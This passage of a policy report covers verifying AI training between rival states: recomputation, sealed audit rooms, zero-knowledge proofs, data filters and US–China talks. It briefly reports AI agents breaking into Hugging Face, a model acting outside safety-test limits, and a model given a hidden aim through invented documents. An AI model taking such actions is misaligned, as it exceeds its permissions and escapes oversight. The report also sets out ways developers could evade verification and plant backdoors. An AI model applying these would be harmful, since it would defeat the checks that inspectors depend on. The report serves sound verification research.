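The researchers then tested ways a developer might cheat. In one attack, the developer spliced two training runs together and did not declare the data from the early part of the second run. The weights jumped abnormally where the runs joined. An attacker could try to disguise the jump by inventing intermediate sets of weights, but these failed the memory test because no training had produced them.

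Adding undeclared data was harder to detect. The memory test missed it entirely because inspectors can't test a model on documents they don't know about. Recomputing the affected segment exposed the addition, even when it was computer code making up only 5% of the segment. But the inspector would first have to pick that segment, either by luck or because the weights had changed by a suspicious amount. Choi and colleagues warn that a modest addition to a few segments could go undetected. A small direct change to the weights, which might plant a backdoor, could also go undetected.

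Their inspector also saw all the data, weights and code. They left the problem of secrecy to later work and suggested a sealed computer cluster as one solution.

The method is harder to apply to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores. The model's attempts become training data, so the developer can't commit to them in advance. The developer could commit to the tasks and the scoring program, then log the attempts as they happen, but the inspector would have to recompute the attempts too. This is a serious gap because developers now use reinforcement learning to teach models hacking and other advanced skills.

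### When honest computers disagree

The small differences that come from rounding in a different order grow over many training steps, so an inspector needs a tolerance. Choi and colleagues and *SciCheck* both compare the error with the amount of training in the segment:

error = distance between the recomputed and claimed weights ÷ distance the weights moved during the segment

Suppose the weights moved 100 units during a segment and the recomputed result is 0.3 units from the claimed one, an error of 0.3%. If honest reruns usually differ by less than 0.5%, the two sides might set the limit at 1%.

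A strict limit causes false accusations. If each check has a 1% chance of failing an honest segment, 300 checks have a 95% chance of producing at least one false alarm. To keep that chance below 5%, the false-alarm rate for each check has to be below about one in 6,000. The inspector could rerun a failed segment several times before accusing anyone, and the agreement should specify the number of reruns.

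A developer could cheat if the limit on numerical differences is too loose. *OVIG* (2026) sets its limit by measuring how much harmless numerical variation occurs in practice, and it compares the adjustments calculated during training rather than only the final weights. But a developer could still push the weights in the same direction in every segment while staying just inside the limit. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), a design for privacy-protecting training, addresses this by capping the running total of these small differences. An enclave recomputes a random selection of steps and certifies the model only if the total stays within its limits.

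Exact agreement would avoid the problem. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (an American nonprofit), Cankaya argues that exact agreement is possible for a finished model's answers. The owner would record the type of chip, the software versions, how it divided the work among chips, and how many requests it processed together. A different computer could then imitate the original order of rounding. Cankaya has demonstrated this on a model with 4 billion weights, using a program not yet designed for speed. Nobody has shown the same for a large training run, and *OVIG* describes exact recomputation as difficult when developers have tuned their training for speed.

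### A working system for 2 billion weights

Liu and Sharma built the most complete system so far, mainly to help scientists trust each other's results. After every update to the weights, their program calculates a short summary of the whole model, fingerprints it together with the data, and adds the fingerprints to a signed chain. It immediately recomputes a random 1% of the updates on the developer's own chips, so the developer doesn't need to keep thousands of saved models.

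This made training at most 19% slower and increased memory use by at most 11% for a model with 2.02 billion weights on two Nvidia chips. In tests on smaller models, the system almost always caught undeclared text in amounts that earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model. But the attackers in these tests spread their changes evenly over the training run. An attacker who falsified a single update would have only a 1% chance of having that update recomputed.

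An inspector can also use the system to get evidence of whether the developer used a particular passage, without reading the rest of the data. This works only for the exact text, because a translation or paraphrase would have a different fingerprint.

Liu and Sharma's practical version runs a disguised program on the developer's machine, and they assume the developer cannot copy or alter the program. This is a reasonable way to discourage a research group from exaggerating its results. But a state could assign an intelligence agency to reverse-engineer the program, so rival states would need to do the recomputation at a site they both guard.

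### Network taps and a sealed room

Cankaya assumes that the data centre's owner and the inspector are hostile governments with the world's best hackers, and that neither trusts any chip the other supplies. The design separates recording the evidence from examining it. Cankaya published the draft to invite corrections, and most of it is still a proposal.

A network tap on the cable that connects a group of AI servers to the outside records all the traffic and calculates fingerprints of it. The tap sends only the fingerprints to the inspecting state, while the owner keeps the traffic. The owner also receives a copy of the tap's signal through a glass fibre that splits the light. The owner can calculate the same fingerprints and compare them with the copy to confirm that the tap is not sending secrets.

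Later, the inspector picks some fingerprints at random. The owner has to bring the matching traffic, and whatever is needed to reproduce it, into a sealed audit room in the same building. If a file is missing or has the wrong fingerprint, the owner fails the check.

The room contains at least three small groups of computers, one trusted by the owner, one by the inspecting state and one by a third party. Each group receives the same files and repeats the calculation, and the groups' conclusions are then compared. A result leaves the room only if the conclusions match. The owner's equipment then sends the result on in a new signal, so that the inspecting state's computer cannot hide information in the signal's timing or light.

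Each side relies on its own computer, which avoids the old dispute over who has the last private access to the information barrier. Both sides have to trust only simple parts, such as the glass splitters and one-way links, which they can examine under a microscope. The inspecting state can use fast AI chips it doesn't trust, because a small, simple computer gives them the inputs but not the owner's claimed answer. A sabotaged chip therefore lacks the information it would need to fake a matching result.

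The owner still takes a considerable risk, because a computer built by its rival handles the weights inside the room. Cankaya accepts that a leak of only a few bits could matter. For example, the rival's computer could disagree on purpose and use the fault as a signal, so the agreement would have to limit the number of unexplained faults. People would also have to guard the room and check it for radio and other hidden signals.

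The design suits running a model better than training one. A few hundred chips that serve customers can work as a closed group, with little more than questions and answers crossing the boundary. Chips that train a large model constantly exchange huge amounts of data, so either the boundary has to surround the whole training cluster or the taps have to sample much faster cables.

| Part of the design | What exists |
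|---|---|
| Network taps | Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange operator, uses 60 devices to record trading traffic, but taps that two hostile states could share still need testing |
| Removal of hidden signals from network traffic | Researchers at Rice University built a version with a programmable switch, but nobody has built the fixed-circuit version Cankaya wants |
| Proof that a server's memory holds nothing undeclared | Early experiments |
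| Sealed room with three groups of computers | A design, based on parts and methods from other fields |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists two further problems that engineers have yet to solve: how to tell from the traffic between chips that a cluster did only the declared work, and how to test for code or data written to fool partial recomputation.

### Proofs that need no sealed room

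With a zero-knowledge proof, the inspector's computers never handle the secrets. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), such proofs can show that an answer came from a committed model, that the developer carried out a training step correctly on committed data, or that the training or the resulting model has some stated property.

The proofs work partly because checking a calculation can be much easier than doing it. Most of a model's work is multiplying tables of numbers. Suppose a developer claims that A × B = C for these tables:

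| Table | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 | 3, 4 |
| B | 5, 6 | 7, 8 |
| C | 19, 22 | 43, 50 |

The inspector picks two random numbers, say 1 and 2, multiplies each row of B by them and adds up the results. This gives (17, 23), and multiplying A by that gives (63, 143). Multiplying C by the original two numbers also gives (63, 143), so the claim passes. If the developer had changed the 50 in C to 51, the result would have been (63, 145). For tables with 10,000 rows and columns, multiplying A by B in full takes a trillion individual multiplications, while the check takes 300 million.

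Zero-knowledge systems apply similar tricks to numbers hidden in cryptographic commitments, so the inspector can check the arithmetic without seeing the numbers. Checking is quick, but the developer has to commit to the intermediate results and prove every kind of operation, which takes far longer than the original calculation.

*zkDL* (2023) claims the first zero-knowledge proof for training a deep-learning model. ZkAudit and Kaizen (both 2024) also prove individual training steps, while zkLLM (2024) proves how a language model calculated an answer. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves a finished model's score on a text. The table combines their figures with those reported by Cankaya and by Liu and Sharma.

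| System | What it proves | Weights in the model | Time to make the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkDL | One training step | 10 million | Under a second |
| ZkAudit | One training step | 3.5 million | 328 seconds |
| Kaizen | One training step | 10.1 million | 882 seconds |
| zkLLM | One calculation over 2,048 tokens | 13 billion | 803 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | The model's score on 512 tokens | 13 billion | 131 seconds, added up from tests of separate parts |

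The times are not directly comparable, because the systems use different kinds of model, proof and hardware. The largest model in the table with a proof of its training steps has about 10 million weights. A model with 2 trillion weights is 200,000 times larger. If proving time grew in proportion to model size, proving one training step would take about two days at zkDL's speed and more than five years at Kaizen's, on the hardware each system used. A large run has many thousands of steps, and each one processes far more data than in these experiments.

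Opinions differ on how soon this gap could close. In June 2026, Peigné, Nguyen and Wang published *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. Liu and Sharma cite it but still consider proofs of every training step usually too slow to be practical. Fine-tuning is an easier place to start, according to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, because a developer can train a small add-on and leave the large base model unchanged.

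Proofs about a model's answers are closer to practical use than proofs about its training, especially when the owner proves only a random sample of them. At zkLLM's speed, one chip can make about 108 proofs a day. Cankaya considers a fleet of 200,000 chips that handles 17 billion requests a day. With 100 chips set aside for proofs, the owner could prove about 11,000 randomly chosen answers a day. If all of them passed, the inspector could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the answers broke the rules. These figures are for a model with 13 billion weights, and Cankaya expects each proof for a model 100 times larger to take about ten times as much computation.

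In the system that Liang and colleagues call a proof of training, the developer commits to the model's weights, the auditor then chooses a text, and the developer proves how well the model predicts it. The system does not check how the model was trained, but it could replace an enclave for some safety evaluations. It protects only the developer's secrets. The developer sees the auditor's text, so the auditor can't safely use it again. The proof is also for a copy of the model with rounded weights, which might behave slightly differently from the original.

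The training method is also difficult to hide. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that a zero-knowledge proof of training conceals the data and weights but not the method, because the inspector has to know which calculation the proof is about. Cankaya cites newer proofs that also hide a model's architecture and reveal only its approximate size, but these work for image-recognition networks, not language models.

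### Was the data harmless?

The methods described so far can show that a developer trained on the data it declared, but an inspector has to examine the contents of that data to know whether it is dangerous. A developer could commit to a dataset full of instructions for making pathogens, train on it honestly and pass every recomputation.

Some rules about training data are mechanical enough that a developer can prove it followed them. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a method in which the developer commits to a dataset and a policy, which could set quotas, for example. The proof fails if the training uses an example that the policy doesn't allow. But somebody first has to decide which examples to allow, and it is often a matter of judgement whether a virology paper is dangerous.

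Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) prove in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* that no zero-knowledge method can cover every calculation that depends on an outside source, such as human judgement, even with much more computing time. Such a method becomes possible if the source digitally signs each answer. For example, a panel of biologists could sign a verdict on every document, but they would have to read the documents to do so.

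A more practical option is to run an agreed filter over the data inside the sealed site, as Shavit suggests for checking rules in general. The developer loads the dataset, and the computers confirm that it matches the fingerprints from training. A program then scores every document for dangerous content and reports only whether the total score is below an agreed limit. The program could search for listed terms, use a small AI model trained to recognise dangerous biology, or use a larger model to examine suspicious passages.

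Running the filter would be cheap compared with training. Using a model takes about two operations per weight for each token, so a filter with 1 billion weights would need this much computing to read 30 trillion tokens:

2 × 1 billion × 30 trillion = 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations

That is about 0.3% of the computing used to train the hypothetical model, and the 1,000 chips in the sealed site could finish it in under two days.

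The number of documents a filter flags is hard to interpret because most of them may be harmless. If the average document has 1,000 tokens, a 30-trillion-token dataset contains 30 billion documents. A filter that wrongly flags only one harmless document in 10,000 would flag about 3 million of them. If the data also contained 500 dangerous documents, finding 450 of them would barely change the total. The developer could reduce this problem by running the same filter before training and removing everything it flags. The later inspection should then find almost nothing.

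But a developer that has the filter can rewrite dangerous documents until they pass. The inspector could keep a second filter secret, commit to its fingerprint before training, and reveal it only inside the sealed site. The developer would want to read this filter before running it on the data, in case it searched for trade secrets. A reasonable compromise is to agree in advance on the type of program and the form of its output, and keep only the list of terms or the filter model's weights secret until the developer has committed to its data.

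Any filter can miss dangers that its designers didn't think of. For example, Anthropic used invented documents about an Oxford study to give a model a hidden aim. A filter for pathogen research would not have flagged them, because they contained no biology. A model can also learn a dangerous skill from documents that are each harmless on their own, such as ordinary textbooks on chemistry and programming. A clean result from a data filter therefore can't replace tests of the finished model.

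Cankaya's design lets an inspector re-examine old records with better software, as long as the owner has kept them. A developer who cheated would then have to get past future filters as well as present ones. The agreement would need to specify how long developers must keep their training data and how often an inspector may search it again.

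## Would Washington and Beijing accept such checks?

By early December 2026, the American and Chinese governments had agreed to discuss the risks of AI and to set up a channel for reporting accidents. No agreement they have announced provides for inspecting a model, testing one jointly, or showing anyone weights or training data. Advisers in both countries have proposed steps toward such checks, and some of those steps would be fairly easy to accept.

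### What the two governments have agreed

The first official talks took place in Geneva in May 2024, and later accounts of them differ. Sun (2026), in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, writes that the two sides discussed the risks of AI technology, global governance and issues of mutual concern. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in the Brookings Institution's *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, say the meeting focused on military uses of AI. They attribute its drift into politics and trade to the United States sending technical experts while China sent political and foreign-policy officials. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* criticizes both delegations because neither came from an institution able to test advanced models. Officials from the National Security Council and the State Department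 led the American team, and China's foreign ministry led the Chinese one.

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments then held no official talks on AI until 2026.

On 19 May 2026, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The announcement gave no agenda. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said the aim was to keep powerful models away from terrorists and other non-state actors.

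The most detailed texts date from Xi's state visit to Washington in September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House and China's State Council side by side. Both texts provide for a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", another round by the end of November, and a channel for reporting AI incidents. They differ mainly in terminology. The American text uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for all AI, while the Chinese text calls it AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said the two leaders had agreed on the American term.

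The accounts of the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November differ more. Bessent told the television channel CNBC the next day that the two leaders had agreed humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview he described a narrower promise, that neither side would launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved. Unlike the first version, this one probably would not cover a single drone choosing a target. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

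At the same summit, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi's position commits China to nothing specific, although it sounds more open to inspection than Trump's. A promise to exchange views doesn't require either government to disclose anything to the other.

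### Proposals for the talks

Xiao, deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University, thinks distrust makes talks more urgent. When two governments distrust each other, one may mistake the other's malfunctioning AI for an attack and retaliate. Xiao proposes a joint technical working group, emergency contact points in the relevant agencies, and meetings in third countries where scientists can compare methods without endangering their future travel. Xiao also asks both governments to avoid imposing new technology restrictions just before a dialogue. The US Commerce Department tightened its controls on AI chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

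Xiao also criticises Beijing, which has asked for substantive technical talks but, as of September, had not publicly said what it wanted from them. As a result, Washington was proposing much of the agenda.

Dong, a colleague at the same centre, disagrees with the common advice to rebuild trust before cooperating. Cold War negotiators relied on satellites, seismic monitoring and on-site inspections because they did not trust each other. Dong wants testing of AI models to be continuous, independent and jointly designed, on the assumption that states will try to evade it. Dong writes that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. So far, this works only for fairly small models.

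MacCarthy and Schonander propose a much more modest arrangement, in which technical officials would meet regularly to share research and testing methods for a short list of dangers, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and unreliable AI in critical infrastructure. Neither side would have to give anything up. MacCarthy and Schonander point to the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, in which each president affirmed a policy that his government already favoured for its own reasons.

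In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) calls a similar approach "AI safety in parallel". Each country makes its own AI safer out of self-interest and tells the other what it is doing. If Chinese officials say they are testing for some danger, the Americans can't simply believe them. But Sheehan thinks a detailed conversation often makes it clear whether the other side has thought seriously about the problem. That is probably right, though such a conversation is better evidence of competence than of honesty, because a government that understood a danger well would also know how to hide it.

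The most ambitious of these proposals comes from a Washington think tank. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) wanted the September talks to consider "pacing", which means slowing AI development so that safety research can keep up. It asked for five results:

- a hotline for urgent safety concerns;
- a shared definition of a "genuine security threat" from AI;
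- a working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting;
- a promise to publish research on controlling AI;
- a joint statement by the two presidents.

The September agreement provided a channel for incidents and set a date for more talks. The published wording on AI included nothing about pacing, defining threats or sharing research.

Shortly before the talks, China's state broadcaster published a post that many observers read as a statement of Beijing's conditions. In it, the broadcaster called for a distinction between real security threats and "merely technological competition". The definition of a security threat could matter a great deal to an inspection agreement, because it would determine what inspectors may look for. The broadcaster also argued that Washington should investigate its own companies, and have third parties audit them, before asking China to restrict its models.

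The Center for American Progress considers this second condition mostly met, because American states are investigating OpenAI and Illinois will require independent audits of leading models from January 2028. That seems generous, since the rules of the federal government's own review are secret and the Illinois audits are more than a year away.

### Who would carry out an agreement?

In both countries, the ability to test advanced models and the authority to act on the results mostly belong to different people. Both Xiao and the Asia Society paper call this an "expertise-authority gap".

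On the American side, CAISI has the most experience testing leading models, but its arrangements with companies are voluntary and it cannot stop a release. The Treasury leads the talks, with a small staff and no traditional role in AI. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, has assessed Anthropic's models for dangerous nuclear knowledge since April 2024. It has done this in a Top Secret setting, so it could hardly share the tests with Chinese officials.

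China divides responsibility for AI among its internet regulator, its industry ministry, its security services and others. None of them both specialises in testing advanced models and has authority across all these areas. CnAISDA, an association launched in 2025, is a network of existing institutions and does not test models itself, so it may not be a suitable partner for CAISI. One member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on an American trade blacklist, which would complicate working with it.

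Asia Society claims that bureaucracy can stop an agreement even when both leaders want one, though not that it matters more than rivalry. Bureaucracy looks like the easier obstacle to remove. Once the American government decided in 2026 that it needed to review new models, it went from an executive order to a working review within a few months.

### Does restraint favour the other side?

Sceptics in both capitals see a slowdown as a trap. Trump has said that stronger regulation could let China overtake the United States. On 8 September, Bessent rejected a pause, saying "the Chinese won't pause". McGuire's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* predicts that Beijing will not negotiate in good faith, and recommends a narrow dialogue combined with maximum pressure through export controls.

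Chinese critics have their own version of this argument. When Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September, the state-run Global Times described his essay as a "Cold War playbook", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). The criticism had some basis, since Amodei had also argued that the United States should slow China's progress, partly by keeping its chip restrictions. Asia Times (2026) reports that some Chinese commentators also believe Washington wanted the talks because it fears losing its lead.

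The two suspicions call for different remedies. Americans mainly fear that China would cheat. CAISI placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier. If both countries promised to pause AI development for eight months and China secretly continued, the American lead could disappear. Reliable inspection would address this fear directly.

Chinese critics have reason to worry even if both countries keep a promise to pause AI development. If the pause lasted eight months and American chip controls stayed in force, China would still be behind and short of chips when development resumed. Inspection wouldn't solve this problem, because neither country would have cheated. Good verification might therefore persuade some American sceptics but not Beijing, unless the agreement also dealt with chips. MacCarthy and Schonander, Sheehan and McGuire all want to keep chip controls out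 of safety talks.

Chinese experts also object to rules made in Washington. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports exchanging evaluation methods but says China would not accept review or compliance frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US", as quoted in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from the newsletter AI Safety in China. A foreign inspection that used only American tests would not meet that condition, however well it protected the weights.

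### Are weights off limits?

Dong writes that scientists should work out how to conduct independent checks "without exposing model weights or trade secrets". This is an academic's view and not official policy, but it is consistent with the draft export rules, which would require a licence to send unpublished weights abroad.

American advisers are often stricter and object even to letting Chinese evaluators use the best models. Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos. MacCarthy and Schonander agree that access might help Chinese institutions defend themselves against cyberattacks, but they want to keep the subject off the agenda. They quote the analyst Paul Triolo, who calls it "politically radioactive" in the United States.

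Chinese researchers argue that nobody can assess a model's safety without access to it. Asia Society warns that officials in Washington could easily take this as a demand for sensitive technology. Both positions are reasonable, and the technical methods described earlier are largely meant to reconcile them. But even when an enclave hides the weights, a Chinese evaluator still learns something about what an American model can do, and many American officials would object to that too.

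### Five steps, from easiest to hardest

The two governments could accept some checks long before others. The table lists five steps in order of how much each side would have to reveal.

| Step | What each side would reveal | Who would find it harder |
|---|---|---|
| Incident notices | That an AI system failed, when, and what it affected | Both, because a notice can expose a weakness |
| Shared test methods | How it looks for a danger, and so which dangers worry it | The United States, where some tests are classified |
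| Parallel home testing | Which models it tests and by what rules, and perhaps the results | The United States over its secret rules, and either side over poor results |
| Confidential joint tests | What a closed model can do, and possibly some test questions | The United States, whose best models are closed |
| Recomputation of training | The date and size of large training runs, with weights and data entering a sealed site | Both, though China may fear more from its data and the United States from its recipes |

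Both governments have accepted incident notices in principle. The United States proposed a notification system on 20 September, and the September agreement followed within a week. The agreement does not define an incident or set a deadline for reporting one.

In *AI Development, Application and Governance in China and the United States* (2026), a collection of essays from Tsinghua, Qi Haotian of Peking University suggests that a notice might give the time of the event, the sectors affected, an early estimate of who was responsible, any signs of deception, and the steps taken to contain the damage. Qi, who is writing about military AI, wants officials to use the channel to establish whether a dangerous event is real and still spreading, and to leave blame for later.

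None of this requires weights or training data. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, a notice could have described the attack without explaining how the model worked. But the American government would have had to quickly learn the facts from OpenAI and then tell a rival that an American company had lost control of its AI. China could face the same embarrassment. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) lists Moonshot's Kimi K3 among the models that have acted outside the limits of a safety test.

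The bigger doubt is whether anyone would use the channel. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) recalls that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. It also quotes a researcher who points out that the proposal leaves out private companies, which will usually know about an accident first.

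**Shared test methods.** Xiao, Cai, Sheehan, and MacCarthy and Schonander all call for some form of shared test methods. The main obstacle is secrecy. Under the June 2026 executive order, American agencies use a classified benchmark to decide which models' hacking abilities are dangerous enough to need special review. The benchmark is classified because the threshold might reveal what the United States can do in cyber operations. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, updated in September 2025, is public and covers cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. The two sides could start by comparing their risk categories and move on to tests later.

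Asia Society suggests that biological, chemical and nuclear misuse may be the easiest subject for Washington and Beijing to agree on, since neither wants such knowledge to spread. But as Guest and Williams argue, tests of whether a model can evade human control are safer to share than tests for such misuse. A useful rule of thumb from Sheehan is that a technique that makes a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable is probably worth sharing, even with an adversary.

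Both countries already test their own companies' models, so each could start by explaining its rules. The United States could publish the framework for its voluntary review. This would partly meet the Chinese demand for openness and need not reveal anything about a particular model. American organisations have demanded publication, and some have sued for it. China could explain whether its own security assessments, which mainly look for forbidden content, also test for dangerous abilities.

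The two governments could probably manage an exchange of rules within a year, but an honest exchange of results would need more confidence than they have now. A government that shares only good results tells its rival very little, while sharing a bad result reveals that its model has a dangerous ability. A reasonable start would be to exchange yes-or-no answers to agreed questions about released models.

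**Confidential joint tests.** The Chinese broadcaster's post also raised "joint testing and possible regulation" of abilities that could cause serious harm, and Dong similarly calls for jointly designed checks. The Center for American Progress wants a working group to explore what the post's suggestion means, and expects the United States to coordinate with its allies before seriously considering any joint mechanism.

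American companies and officials would probably refuse to let Chinese evaluators test their best closed models, even in an enclave. Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict access to their models in China, and as of July the US government still limited Mythos 5 to approved American users. The United States would also get little in return now, because CAISI can download most leading Chinese models and test them without asking. If Chinese companies stopped publishing their best weights, American officials would need Beijing's cooperation to test them, and would have a reason to offer access in return.

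Washington and Beijing are much more likely to accept a joint test of an open-weight model using public questions. The test would show whether their evaluators can agree on a result, but it would not reveal anything about either side's secret models.

Engineers have proposed recomputing training as a check, but none of the diplomatic proposals described here asks for it. Sun favours cooperation but thinks the two countries are unlikely to open up about their most sensitive weapons soon, partly because verification is so difficult, and recommends cooperating on less sensitive subjects. Training records could also expose any Chinese use of distillation and banned chips, while American companies would worry about revealing their training methods.

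The more basic problem is that neither government has agreed to any limit on training, so inspectors would have nothing to enforce. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter, endorsed by OpenAI and Anthropic, asking the US government to support international efforts to slow automated AI development. Anthropic has also called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing". The two companies' support matters because they own weights and data that inspectors would need. But Bessent rejected a pause after the letter appeared, and Trump repeated his opposition to global rules in November. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, but tariffs are likely to take up much of their time.
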